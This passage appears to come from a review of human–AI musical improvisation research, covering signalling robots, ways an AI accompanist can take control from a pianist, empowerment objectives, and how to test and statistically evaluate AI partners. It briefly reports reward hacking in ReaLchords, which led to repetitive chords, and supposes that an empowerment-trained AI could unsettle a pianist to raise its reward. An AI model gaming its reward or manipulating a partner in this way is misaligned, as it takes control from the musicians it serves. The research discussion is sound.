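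An AI can also show how confident it is without revealing what it will play. *In a Silent Way* (McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes an AI drummer with a simple cartoon face. The drummer learned from three hours of duets between human drummers and wind players, and it generates each bar from the previous three. The face smiles, widens its eyes and looks at the musician when the drummer is confident in its predictions, and frowns and looks away when it isn't.

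Seven experienced improvisers each played four three-minute sessions. The face could show the AI's real confidence, show the opposite, or stay blank. After each session, the musicians answered questions about flow, the feeling of being absorbed in an activity and in control of it. Their scores averaged 4.00 out of 5 with the accurate face, 3.74 with the blank one and 3.57 with the inverted one.

McCormack and colleagues report a significant difference between the truthful and inverted faces, but a paired t-test on the seven musicians' published scores gives a $p$-value of about 0.2. Two of the seven scored higher with the inverted face, so the study is weak evidence that honest signals help. The researchers also played recordings to online listeners, who judged the drums and saxophone better balanced in the truthful condition 55% of the time. The listeners compared only three pairs of recordings,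 all by a saxophonist on the research team, and other recordings might have given a different result.

The model's confidence is easy to misread as a sign of quality. As McCormack and colleagues explained to the musicians, the face reflects how strongly the model favours certain next notes over others. An AI accompanist stuck on one chord could be almost certain to play it again. Its smile would correctly signal that the next chord is predictable, but a pianist who took the smile as approval would have less reason to try something new.

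### Gaze as an instruction

Pollert's thesis tested a signalling partner that makes no music, a robotic lamp that danced while groups of three improvised. The lamp turned its head toward one player or avoided their eyes, and a hidden operator chose where it looked. Twenty-four people took part in eight sessions, with four conditions that varied the lamp's gaze and whether it moved in time with the music.

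Many players took a direct look as a cue to solo. Whenever the lamp took part, players named it as the leader more often than any individual player. The lamp had more influence on whom players paid attention to when it looked directly at them and moved to the beat than when it avoided their eyes. Flow and enjoyment were high in every condition and did not differ significantly between conditions.

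Some players felt the lamp's look as pressure, so a look meant only to show that an AI is listening may push someone into a solo they don't want. In a separate comparison of movements, a long gaze seemed confident but could also seem threatening, while a look from below seemed friendly and curious. Because a person controlled the lamp's gaze, the study doesn't show whether a program could choose the right moment to look.

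### Signals through touch

Partner dancers can signal without looking at each other, because a push or pull through the arms conveys speed and direction. In 2015, Tiffany Chen and colleagues had ten blindfolded expert dancers lead a wheeled robot forward and backward while holding its arms. The robot measured the forces on its arms and moved accordingly, on average about 224 ms behind the dancer. It did better when its arms were stiff, since loose arms absorb part of the push. Six of the ten dancers agreed that it was a good follower.

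A robot could use the same contact to lead, by starting to pull before it steps. Its partner would feel this at once, without having to watch a screen or interpret a gesture. But a pull is harder to ignore than a nod, so if the robot pulls at the wrong moment, the dancer has to resist it or step.

### What the human shows the AI

Musicians also signal to the AI, sometimes without intending to. Haile, the drum-playing robot that performed with Shimon, treats loud or dense playing as a sign that the human is leading. When the human plays softly or sparsely, Haile takes over, holding the tempo with one arm and improvising with the other. Shimon starts a solo when the keyboard player has been silent for long enough. Musicians don't have to learn a command for either rule, but a drummer who plays softly just because the passage calls for it may make Haile take over by mistake.

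Signals from the body are even harder to interpret. McCormack and colleagues gave their AI drummer the human player's skin conductance, which changes with sweating and can reflect effort or emotion. The data made no noticeable difference to the musicians' experience, and the model predicted the training duets about equally well without it. The team suspects that the wristband that measured it picked up the arm movements needed to play.

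An explicit signal is clearer, but the robot has to detect it. Hoffman and Weinberg describe another marimba robot that uses both kinds of signal. When the volume drops, it looks for a nod, and it takes its turn only if it detects one. Suppose a pianist plays quietly 40 times in a session but means to hand over the lead in only 10 of them. A robot that relied on volume alone would interrupt 30 times. If it also waited for a nod, and its camera detected eight of the ten real nods and one false one, it would interrupt once and miss two offers. After each missed nod, the pianist would have to nod again or keep playing, unsure whether the robot had noticed.

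## Keeping the AI from taking over

A robot that misses a nod from the pianist interrupts the music for only a bar or two. A takeover lasts longer, and an AI accompanist can cause one even if every chord it plays fits the tune. Designers need to know how the human is losing control before they choose a remedy, because a remedy for one form of takeover can make another worse.

### Five forms of takeover

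An AI can leave a pianist no room to come in by playing on every beat, in every register, and through pauses the pianist left on purpose. An observer can count how often the AI leaves a gap of at least a beat and how often the pianist gets to use it. Counting notes isn't enough, because a drummer may play constantly without crowding anyone, while one loud, sustained bass note can determine the harmony for everyone else.

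An AI can also fail to adjust, which forces the human to do so. In the timing model described earlier, a machine that never corrects leaves the human to make all the timing corrections. Similarly, an accompanist that never changes key leaves the human to make all the harmonic adjustments. Listeners may not notice because the pair can still sound excellent, but the player feels the extra work. An observer can detect the problem only when the two players disagree, such as when the pianist moves to a new key and tries to stay there. The observer then notes who follows whom. If the pianist always gives way, the AI is deciding the key.

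Sometimes the music narrows to a few safe patterns. Reward hacking led ReaLchords to repeat chords, which left musicians feeling less in control. *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative models respond to vague requests with the most common patterns in their training data, such as familiar keys and regular metres. Its study of 180 music practitioners used typed prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about live play. In a jam, the pianist would notice the AI responding to very different phrases in the same way. An observer could count the AI's distinct chord patterns early and late in the session. The pianist's distinct phrases are worth counting too, since the pianist may also stop trying unusual things.

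An AI that plays too fast can take control from a human partner even when it responds to what they play. At 120 beats per minute, an AI that picks a chord every sixteenth note makes eight choices a second. If a pianist needs half a second to hear that a chord is wrong and play something against it, the AI has made four more choices by then, and the pianist notices that every objection comes too late. Kim and colleagues expect future live agents to have superhuman reaction times, which would help them keep up with people but also widen the gap between the AI's speed and the human's. An observer can look for this problem by comparing how long the AI's new ideas stay open to change with how long the human takes to answer them.

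Finally, an AI can hand control to a third party, such as an audience. The player then notices changes unrelated to what anyone on stage is playing. A recording may not show the cause, so an observer has to find out who can change the AI's settings, and when.

### Choosing, starting and deciding

*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) provides terms for telling these cases apart. Based on a review of 172 papers, it divides control over a shared creative process into three parts. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions. Initiative is the ability to contribute without waiting for the other partner. Authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process. Each can lie with the human, the AI, or somewhere in between, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

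In a hypothetical ten-minute jam, a pianist chooses the notes and an AI chooses the chords, so they share autonomy. The AI tries twelve key changes and the pianist tries three, so most of the initiative comes from the AI. The pianist goes along with three of the AI's changes and stays in the old key for the other nine. Each of those nine times, the AI returns to the old key within a bar, so the pianist has the final say on all of the AI's changes.

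Suppose the AI stays in the new key after each refusal until the pianist gives in. It chooses as freely as before and starts just as many ideas, but authority has moved to the AI, and it has taken over the jam. An AI that only repeats a loop of chords, whatever the pianist does, also has a great deal of authority, although it shows no initiative after the loop begins.

Issak and colleagues used their framework to classify six existing systems. One is *Cyborg*, an improvised theatre show in which a performer speaks lines written by a language model. A human curator selects the lines first, so authority is fully human even though the model shares the autonomy. They classed LuminAI and Shimon as sharing all three parts of control with the human. They reason that in improvisation the process is the product, so there is no final outcome for anyone to have authority over.

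That reasoning leaves out decisions that performers have to make while playing. Singh and colleagues use the label "no control" for cases where the human can't alter or remove the AI's contributions. Every note an audience has already heard fits that label, but a musician may still be able to influence the next bar, so authority in a jam mostly applies to what happens next.

Shimon's classification also shows why the setting matters. Issak and colleagues cite the tempo experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which Shimon followed a fixed programme and the pianists had no authority over the tempo. Musicians may have more authority in other performances with the robot.

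The balance can also shift during a collaboration. *Gamification of Control in Co-Creativity through Design Cards* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld) turns a 2026 update of the framework into a card game for designers and users. The update adds ten attributes, including trust, friction, adaptability and time. A pianist might want an unfamiliar AI to hold back for the first few minutes and propose more once the two have found a common style.

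### When the audience steers the AI

*CrowdForge* (Hopkins, Ma et al., 2026) describes two performances by a guitarist and a DJ, for audiences of 5 and 14 people. Each performance had three sets of about seven minutes. Before each set, the audience voted by phone on the music, the projected visuals or both. The musical options included genre, tempo, the AI's instruments and the guitarist's tone. A language model adapted for music then generated clips to match the votes, the DJ chose which ones to play, and the guitarist improvised over them.

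The guitarist wrote afterwards that "all the agency is taken away from me," but the AI was only part of the reason. Audience members sometimes chose combinations to see what the guitarist could cope with, and one admitted picking extreme options to have a visible influence. The audience voted before each set, so they could not correct a bad combination halfway through. Hopkins and colleagues describe a model that received the audience's choices but not the guitarist's playing, which could affect the next clip only through the DJ. The DJ also felt limited by the available clips. The guitarist might have felt much the same with a human band that obeyed the same votes.

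The sets in which the audience controlled only the visuals could help separate these causes, but the published account doesn't report whether the guitarist felt freer in them. Fourteen audience members rated how much agency each of six musical settings gave them, and only the guitarist's tone scored significantly above neutral. This suggests that the audience gained some of its sense of control by taking a choice away from the guitarist.

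The guitarist also found the performances rewarding despite losing control. The odd combinations led them to play things they would not otherwise have considered, and the moments when everything came together felt "magical".

Control could instead move back during a performance. *Stringesthesia* (Hopkins, Doherty and colleagues, 2023) presents an improvised performance in which musical agency shifts between audience and performer according to trust, whereas the guitarist in CrowdForge had to wait for the next vote.

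### The best scorer was the least popular partner

CrowdForge had no second AI for comparison. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Lukas Mayer and colleagues compared five AI partners in a game, measuring how well they performed and which ones people preferred. Each of the 287 players shared a circular arena with an AI, and both intercepted moving targets worth up to 15 points each for a team score. Each person played three-minute rounds with two of the five agents. The number of targets was limited to five in one set of rounds and fifteen in the other, and the order varied. At each limit, players chose which of their two agents they preferred.

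| Agent | What it did | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Planned its best route and disregarded the human | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the human was about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Did the same, and kept to the half of the arena away from the human | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Did the same as Omit, but paused before each new target for about as long as the human did | 50% | 54% |
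| Bottom-Feeder | Did the same as Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent scored the most points of any agent, and its human partners scored the fewest. When targets were scarce, its teams had the highest total, closely followed by Omit's. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Being considerate therefore lowered the team's score little or not at all, and people rejected the Ignorant agent about four times out of five.

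People tended to choose AI agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Neither the human's score nor the AI's predicted which agent people preferred. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took targets they were already pursuing. Scores and other measurements from the game predicted 62% of choices, while players' ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%, so the game measurements evidently left out much of what mattered to the players.

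The result agrees with the finding in *Geometry Friends* that people preferred partners that followed their initiative. It is harder to apply to improvisation. The Omit agent could always identify the target to leave alone because the human had clicked on it, but an AI in a jam has to infer what the pianist is doing and may get it wrong.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct way to stop an AI from filling all the space is to limit its density and loudness. A designer could cap the AI's notes per bar at the pianist's average over the last four bars and keep it a few decibels quieter than the pianist. But when the pianist stops playing to offer the AI a solo, that average falls to zero and the AI falls silent just as its turn begins. A fixed cap avoids this problem but prevents the AI from building to a climax. The Bottom-Feeder agent, which limited itself to minor contributions,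 is a rough parallel. It was the most popular agent when targets were scarce, but when they were plentiful, people chose it less than half the time and rated it less competent than all the others.

An AI also needs to be able to choose silence, which neither ReaLchords' training nor LuminAI's list of responses encourages. According to Issak and colleagues, LuminAI starts dancing on its own if the human hasn't begun within a set time, so a dancer who stands still to think soon has to respond to a moving partner. But a pianist can't tell whether a silent AI is listening or has crashed, and if training rewards leaving room too much, the AI may learn to hardly play at all.

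The Delay agent matched its pauses to the human's last five response times, so it couldn't win more points just by acting faster. When targets were scarce, people scored more with it than with any other agent, but they chose it only half the time. A partner that waits can therefore help people contribute even if they don't especially enjoy playing with it.

Yielding when the human changes course addresses an AI's refusal to adjust, but recognising the change is difficult. Suppose one in ten of the pianist's notes, at random, is a decoration outside the key. An AI that yields to every such note will change key needlessly about every ten notes. If it waits for three in a row, false alarms drop to about one in 1,100 notes, but it responds later to real key changes. The delay can be longer than three notes because the old and new keys usually share some notes. Yielding also fails when both partners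 do it, as happened with the cooking agents that got stuck waiting for each other.

Short commitments leave the human time to object before a planned chord becomes final, but they also make the plan less dependable, as musicians found when they tried *ReaLJam* without a commit time. Mayer and colleagues had a similar problem with agents that continuously recalculated their routes, so they let an agent change its plan only if the new one was worth at least 20% more points. In pilot tests, players found agents with lower thresholds erratic and those with higher thresholds rigid. An accompanist could also keep its planned chord unless another was clearly better, but it would need a way to score chords, and the scoring could favour safe, repetitive ones.

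An instant stop lets the human cut off anything the AI plays, but it must silence the loudspeaker as well as the model. If a system generates music in 1.5-second chunks and the stop only prevents the next chunk, the current one may play for another 1.5 seconds. A pianist would also need to operate the stop with a pedal, since both hands are busy. Stopping the AI leaves a gap that the audience will hear, so a performer may tolerate a lot of unwanted playing before using it. The performer also can't use the stop to make the AI play a little less.

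It matters who can stop the AI's output from reaching the audience. The DJ in CrowdForge could leave a clip out, but the guitarist had to communicate with the DJ through gestures. *Cyborg*'s curator goes further by checking each line before the audience hears it. That takes time and an extra person, and nobody could check each of an AI accompanist's chords when a new one may arrive every eighth of a second.

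### Measuring the human's influence

These safeguards restrict what the AI does. An alternative is to train it to preserve what the human can still change. Researchers measure this with empowerment, which *AvE* (2020) describes as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states that a person can reach. An assistant trained to increase empowerment doesn't need information about the person's goal. It tries to remove obstacles so that the person can reach the goal without help.

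Suppose a pianist is about to play one of four equally likely phrases. One suggests C major, and the others suggest F major, G major and A minor. The outcome to measure is the AI's chord in the next bar.

| What the AI does | Possible chords | Pianist's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the chord that each phrase suggests | 4 | 2 bits |
| Plays C major after two of the phrases and G major after the other two | 2 | 1 bit |
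| Always plays C major | 1 | 0 bits |
| Picks one of the four chords at random | 4 | 0 bits |
| Follows the phrase half the time and otherwise picks at random | 4 | 0.45 bits |

In the first three rows, the influence is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible chords. In the fourth row, four chords are possible but the pianist has no effect on which one comes. The general formula therefore uses mutual information:

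$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $A$ is the pianist's phrase and $S$ is the AI's chord. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the chord before the phrase is known, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. In the last row, the matching chord comes 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5%, so knowing the phrase reduces the uncertainty only from 2 bits to 1.55. The pianist has less than a quarter as much influence over an AI that follows half the time as over one that always follows.

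Classic empowerment is the highest value this formula can reach if the human chooses their actions to maximise it. For training, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, which depends on how the human actually behaves. If a pianist is happy in C major and plays the C major phrase 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, effective empowerment is only about 0.24 bits, even when the AI follows perfectly. The AI could therefore earn more reward by unsettling the pianist into changing key more often.

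An empowerment reward also depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome included the pianist's own notes, even playing along with a recording would score 2 bits, because the four phrases sound different whatever the recording does. If only the AI's response counts, an AI that always copies its partner gets the highest score, but dancers found that copying gave them too little to work with. The AI would therefore also need a reward for contributing something new.

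Most of the work on empowerment has been in simulations and games. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-creativity* (2018) suggests that a creative game partner could use it to leave the human's options open without modelling their intentions. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) reverses the objective with an adversarial character that tries to reduce the player's empowerment. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) identifies the amount of computation required as an obstacle to wider use in games. The pianist's four phrases, for example, can form 65,536 sequences over eight bars, so the computation grows quickly.

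Increasing one person's influence can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower a simulated user in small grid worlds with a simulated bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. If an AI at a concert like CrowdForge treated the audience as its user, the guitarist would be in the bystander's position.

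*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining the power of everyone affected into a single objective. It also points out that classic empowerment does not account for people's limited reasoning or whether they achieve their goals. For example, a performer may have many options in theory but think of only two in the half-second before the next beat.

Nobody appears to have tried an empowerment objective in live improvisation. Researchers could start by using it only as a measurement, playing the same set of phrases to several accompanists and calculating how much each accompanist's next chord depended on the phrase. This would detect an accompanist that did not adjust to the phrases, even if its chords were varied and pleasant.

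### When musicians want to give up control

Whether performers want to keep control depends partly on whether they see the AI as a tool or a partner. In a workshop reported in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes, 2025), five trained musicians composed short pieces with one another or with an AI that reharmonised their music. The group strongly resisted calling the AI a collaborator, saying it lacked empathy and human experience. One said a machine had no right to an opinion. They preferred a tool whose agency they could adjust, and one described a slider between letting the AI take over and letting it do "little bits".

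Krol and colleagues later built a tool that produces variations on a musician's ideas, and six musicians used it for two weeks. They mostly kept short fragments and discarded the rest, which helped them feel that the music was still theirs. A performer can't sort through an AI's output this way while playing, and using a slider requires a free hand. Workshop participants had asked for control, but one of the six, a composer, wrote in a journal that the tool's greatest benefit was forcing them to "relinquish some of that control" and abandon old habits.

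George Lewis built *Voyager* on the principle that the computer should not be subordinate to the player. A partner that obeyed every instruction would be closer to an instrument, which would be a failure for his purposes. The program analyses and responds to an improviser's playing, but it also generates music from its own internal processes. In MOSAAIC's terms, *Voyager* has a good deal of autonomy and initiative, and the player can't order it to follow. The player isn't subordinate either, because they can answer the program, ignore it, play against it or stop.

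Krol's participants saw AI's lack of human experience as a drawback, but it can also appeal to musicians. In *Jess+* (2024), musicians who improvised with a robot arm said they felt able to take risks and challenge it. One explained that psychological complications can get in the way when playing with a person, especially a new one, and that the arm offered a freedom that takes much longer to establish between people.

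Some performers consider giving up control a skill. *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (Wang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examines five duo performances on two instruments that feed an AI model's output back into its input. Yichen Wang's instrument processes sound through a model trained on voices and tends to go quiet. Charles Martin's instrument generates changes to a synthesiser's notes and settings and tends to move off in new directions. The two musicians reviewed the recordings separately and then compared their reflections.

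At first, Wang felt in control when her instrument's sound was changing, while Martin felt in control when his was stable. By the last performance, they had swapped views, although the instruments' behaviour hadn't changed. They also disagreed about a sparse passage in the fourth performance. Martin heard tight control over both instruments, while Wang felt she had given some of her agency to her instrument and needed to regain influence. An observer with only the recording could not have told whether an instrument had taken over or its player had deliberately given up control. A slider labelled "AI control" might not have helped either, since the two players would have meant different things by it.

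Both musicians learned ways to take control back. Wang used what they call injection, a burst of noise that restarts or redirects the model. Martin used funnelling, making small, almost constant movements on a touchpad. These fill the model's recent history with his own gestures, so it can interrupt only briefly. As the musicians came to trust these techniques, they let the instruments play independently for longer. But with funnelling, Martin has to keep working to prevent the instrument from leading.

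Handing over control in this way is a choice as long as the performer knows what they are giving up and can take it back in time to affect the music. The guitarist in CrowdForge had experience of performances with audience participation, but still couldn't take back the tempo or the guitar tone until the next set. Wang and Martin could intervene during a performance, on instruments they had built and developed over many months. A newcomer could hand control to the same instruments just as easily, but without Wang and Martin's techniques, they might only be able to regain it by switching the instruments off.

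## Testing with people and judging how far the results carry

The two performers in the study by Wang and colleagues had practised with such instruments for more than two years, whereas most people who test an AI partner play with it for a few minutes. In that time, researchers have to find out separately whether the partner adapts, whether the player can influence it and whether the music is worth hearing, because an AI can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

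### Running a test

Suppose researchers claim that their AI accompanist adapts to pianists it has never played with. They should first specify what "adapts" means, because it could mean several things. They could claim, for example, that when a pianist changes key, the accompanist's chords fit the new key within eight beats more often than those of a partner that ignores the pianist. An experiment could refute that claim. Musicians might still dislike an accompanist that passes this test, so the claim that they enjoy playing with it needs its own measure.

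The researchers then choose partners to compare with the AI. A partner that loops a pleasant chord sequence in the starting key shows how good a session can sound when the pianist does all the adjusting. A recording of the AI's chords from another pianist's session is a stricter comparison because it has the AI's sound, style and variety but can't respond. If pianists rate the recording as highly as the live AI, they didn't notice a difference from the AI's responses. A hidden human who plays only chords, with the same sound and delay as the AI, shows how well a partner could do under those conditions.

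Researchers can also replay the human's part. *MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) describes an accompanist for Arabic maqam music, a tradition built on modes with intervals smaller than a semitone. The program turns a keyboard player's notes into text prompts for Lyria RealTime, a Google model that accepts new prompts while it streams music. Du and colleagues fed the same playing to several versions of the program, each with a part removed or changed. With one fixed prompt, the accompaniment largely stopped responding to the player. Prompts that spelled out the notes of the mode produced significantly more quarter-tones. Using identical input makes it easy to see which parts of the program matter, but replayed playing can't change in response to a bad chord, so researchers still need to test with live players.

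Players need time to get used to the system. In the test of the adversarially trained accompanist, Wu and colleagues gave musicians a short demonstration and one minute of practice. A minute is enough to learn the controls, but during the test pianists will still be learning how the AI tends to play. It is safer to have each pianist practise until they meet a standard, such as playing two eight-bar passages without losing the beat, than to set a fixed practice time.

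Counterbalancing spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the partners. Three partners can come in six orders, so with twelve pianists, two can play in each order and every partner comes first four times. In *ReaLJam*'s test, the baseline always came first. Any improvement with practice would have favoured every changed setting, and any tiredness would have favoured the baseline. Repeating the baseline later without telling the musicians would have shown how large these effects were.

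During each session, the pianist changes key on a private cue, such as a light, at a time the AI can't predict. The choice of key matters because C major shares six of its seven notes with G major but only two with C sharp major, so an accompanist that never left C major could seem to cope with a move to G. On some cues, the pianist should stay in the same key, because harmony varies from bar to bar even without a key change. The pianist should also play a few deliberate wrong notes, to check that the AI doesn't adapt to every one.

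The researchers record both players on a single clock, noting when the computer sent each chord and when the pianist heard it. They also save the AI's drafted chords and everything needed to restart it from any bar. They can then return to one moment, change only the pianist's last phrase and run the AI again. If it chooses chords partly at random, they need perhaps a hundred runs with each phrase. If both phrases lead to the same mix of chords, the pianist's phrase didn't influence the AI at that point, even if the players felt that it did.

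The pianist gives ratings straight after playing with each partner, before hearing a playback or anyone's opinion. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, asked people to steer a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. A trial succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. People did almost the same thing in both cases, yet reported more control after a success. Applause could raise a musician's rating in the same way. The interview comes last, so that talking about the session doesn't change the ratings.

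### What each measure catches

| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony match | Chords that clash with the melody | Dull chords, deliberate tension, and which player did the adjusting |
| Diversity | Repetition | Whether the varied chords fit the melody |
| Asynchrony | Loose timing | Who corrected, and whether a note was meant to be off the beat |
| Recovery time after a change | Slow or failed adaptation | Who gave way, unless the log shows it |
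| Leadership lag | Who moves first | Whether moving first influenced the other player |
| Felt agency | How much control the player experienced | How much the AI's output depended on the player |
| Listener preference | Whether the result appeals to an audience | What it was like to play, and whether the AI was responding at all |

Harmony and diversity need to be read together because an AI can score high on either by ignoring the other. Each note belongs to six of the 24 major and minor three-note chords, so an accompanist that picked among them at random would match the melody 25% of the time and have very high diversity. Holding C major throughout, as in the earlier example, gives a perfect match but the lowest possible diversity. Averaging the two scores doesn't solve the problem, because which AI ranked highest would depend on how much weight each score gets.

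Wu and colleagues plot each accompanist's harmony score against its variety score. One accompanist is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. By that standard, the adversarially trained accompanist beat ReaLchords in the live sessions, but neither it nor the imitation model was clearly better than the other, because the imitation model was more varied but clashed more often.

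Their diversity measure, the Vendi score, starts from a table $K$ of how similar each pair of $N$ chord sequences is, from 0 to 1. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$, the score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Four identical sequences score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. Two pairs of identical sequences score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common. The score depends on which sequences the researchers include. For the live sessions, Wu and colleagues pooled short passages from all the musicians who played with a model. A model that repeated one loop for each of twelve pianists, but a different loop each time, could score close to 12 even though each pianist heard only one loop. Also scoring each session separately would reveal this repetition.

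Average recovery time can mislead if it leaves out the key changes from which the AI never recovers. Suppose accompanist A recovers after four beats in six out of ten key changes and never recovers in the other four, while B always takes six beats. If researchers average only the recoveries, A looks faster, at four beats against six. The share of key changes that end in recovery within eight beats is a fairer measure, at 60% for A and 100% for B. The log must also show whether the AI or the pianist adjusted, since the harmony improves even if the pianist gives up and returns to the old key.

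### Felt control and actual influence

A player's sense of agency can rise even as their influence falls. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned it away. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had felt.

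With this hidden help, the computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at a delay of 100 ms, 43.5% at 400 ms and 50.4% at 700 ms. The help made no difference to how much control the students felt at 100 ms, but at 400 and 700 ms they felt more in control with it and reached the square sooner. Only one student noticed that the dot had not responded to many of the commands. Wen and colleagues conclude that when a delay makes it hard to connect actions with their effects, people judge their control by how well the task is going. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites earlier work in which people's ratings of control followed their performance even when they knew that something else had caused most of it.

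Several of the music systems described earlier respond more slowly than 400 ms. If pleasant chords feel like success, a pianist may credit their own playing for chords that would have sounded much the same without it. This extrapolates from students who had a target to reach, which improvisers don't have. Wen and colleagues expect people to judge their control differently when they have no goal.

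A pianist can also influence the AI without feeling it. If the AI responds to every phrase but only four bars later, or in a form the pianist doesn't recognise, rerunning the model from the log will show a strong effect while the pianist reports none. A designer needs to measure influence as well as collect ratings to know which problem to fix. A high rating with little influence suggests that the AI is playing chords that suit almost anything, while a low rating with a lot of influence suggests that it needs to respond sooner or more clearly.

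Psychologists also measure agency indirectly, using intentional binding. When people feel they caused something, they tend to judge the interval between their action and its effect as shorter than it was. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people click on a target and a tone followed. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and strong help. These people knew they were getting help, whereas Wen's students mostly did not. This may be one reason strong help had opposite effects on the two measures. In a jam session, one action is rarely followed by one clear effect, and asking a pianist to estimate an interval would interrupt the music.

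A questionnaire should distinguish "I was in control" from "we were in control". *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets* cites a study in which people producing a sequence of tones together felt more joint control when both adapted than when mainly one did. Measuring timing can't replace asking people about control, since *Timing Markers of Interaction Quality During Semi-Hocket Singing* found only weak correlations between felt joint agency and timing errors in pairs of singers.

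Even when people rate the statement "I was in control", they may partly be rating the team. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* reviews an experiment by Dewey and colleagues in which one partner could move a tracker only to the left and the other only to the right. People felt most in control when both joysticks worked properly. They may have been rating the pair, or taking personal credit for success, so the researchers repeated the experiment and also asked people to rate their partner's control. Tests of AI accompanists could also ask people to rate the AI's control.

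*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) separates further feelings that a single question would mix up. The study tested a tool for making pictures, stories and videos that shows the user its assumptions before it generates anything. Eight people from the researchers' own institution used the tool for half an hour and rated its effect on each of four feelings from 1 (diminished) to 5 (strengthened), with 3 meaning unchanged.

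| Feeling | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.09 | 0.84 |
| Control of the process | 3.89 | 0.69 |
| Ownership of the work | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Authorship, or willingness to claim public credit | 2.75 | 1.13 |

Participants agreed much less about ownership than about control. One participant chose from the tool's suggestions at every step but "definitely felt no ownership" of the final product. A musician could likewise steer an AI successfully and still not feel that the music was their own.

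The ratings are weak evidence for the tool itself because only eight people took part, and they compared it with their usual AI tools from memory. Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure felt agency because it doesn't reliably track who contributed what. That is a reason to measure influence as well when testing a live partner.

A single rating at the end can also hide changes during a session. When Caillon and colleagues tested a live model, one user felt a good amount of control over creating the first sound but "a lot less control" over fine adjustments. A new prompt could suddenly "take over the track". Asking separately about starting, adjusting and stopping the music would reveal these differences.

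### How many players are enough

Many of the studies in this field have between six and twelve players, which limits what they can prove. Suppose each of twelve pianists says which of two accompanists they prefer. If the accompanists were equally good, each answer would be like a coin toss. The two-sided sign test asks how often chance alone would produce a majority at least as large, in either direction. For $m$ or more of $n$ players on one side,

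$$p = \frac{2}{2^n}\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

Twelve coin tosses can come out in 4,096 ways, and $66 + 12 + 1 = 79$ of them have at least ten heads. If ten of twelve pianists agree, the two-sided $p$ is therefore $2 \times 79/4096 = 0.039$, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If nine agree, a majority of three to one, $p$ is 0.146, which is not significant.

The last column of the table below shows how likely a study is to get a significant result if three quarters of all pianists prefer the new accompanist.

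| Players | How many must agree | $p$ | $p$ if one fewer agrees | Chance of detecting a real 75% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 | 18% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.146 | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.115 | 62% |
| 30 | 21 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 80% |

A study with twelve players would detect this large preference less than half the time, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean two partners are equally good. The sign test also leaves out answers of "no difference", which reduces the sample further. If one of six players has no preference, even a unanimous vote by the other five gives only $p = 0.063$. Tests that use the size of each rating can detect a consistent difference with fewer players, but they rely on more assumptions about the ratings.

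Asking more questions makes a false alarm more likely. Three partners make three pairs, and three questions about each pair make nine comparisons. If the partners were identical and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or about 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0056 here. All twelve players would then have to agree for a result to be significant, since eleven give $p = 0.0063$.

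Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and is less strict. It tests the smallest $p$-value first and relaxes the limit after each significant result. Suppose twelve, eleven and ten of the twelve pianists prefer the new accompanist on three questions, with $p$-values of 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.039. Bonferroni compares all three with 0.017 and finds only the first two significant. Holm compares them with 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 in turn and finds all three significant.

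Wu and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction in the 24-person listening test of their audio accompanists. They reported paired t-tests for the live test with twelve musicians but mentioned no correction, so its significant ratings are less secure than they look. *ReaLJam*'s test with six musicians involved 32 comparisons. Even if all six players agree, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.031, which misses the significance threshold of 0.025 after correction for just two comparisons. A study of that size is more useful for finding problems than for ranking settings.

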